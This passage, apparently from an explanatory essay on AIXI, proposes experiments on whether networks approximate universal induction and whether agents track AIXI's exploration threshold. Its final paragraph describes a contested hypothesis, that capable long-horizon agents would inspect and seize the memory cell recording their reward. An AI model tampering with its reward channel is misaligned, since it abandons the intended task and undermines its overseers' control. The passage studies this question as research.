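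For prediction, researchers could study untrained networks, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose. An informative test would use a sequence that a very short program generates through a long calculation, but that also looks like a more complicated pattern a network can recognise at once. Given more computing power, a system that approximates universal induction should shift its predictions towards those of the short program, whereas one that relies on easily recognised patterns should keep using the pattern until the data contradict it.

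Researchers need a different test for action, which could be modelled on the one where networks matched CTW. They can calculate the ideal choices exactly if the class of worlds is small enough. In the earlier example with two levers, AIXI tries the unfamiliar lever only if more than 128 steps remain. An agent that approximates AIXI should change its behaviour near that threshold, and near the new one when researchers change the odds or the rewards. An agent that has only learned that exploring usually helps would have no reason to track these changes closely.

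The dispute about reward is harder to test, because systems trained in short episodes under close supervision provide little evidence for either side. Researchers would need an agent that keeps learning over a long period, in a contained setting where it can easily find out whether its reward comes from doing the task or from the memory cell that records the reward. If the founders of AIXI Labs are right, more capable agents with longer horizons should increasingly investigate the cell and take control of it. The critic would instead expect better training to keep them working on the task. The critic would also like to see an example of a series of agents that get better at working out what people want, until one stops caring what the reward was meant to indicate.
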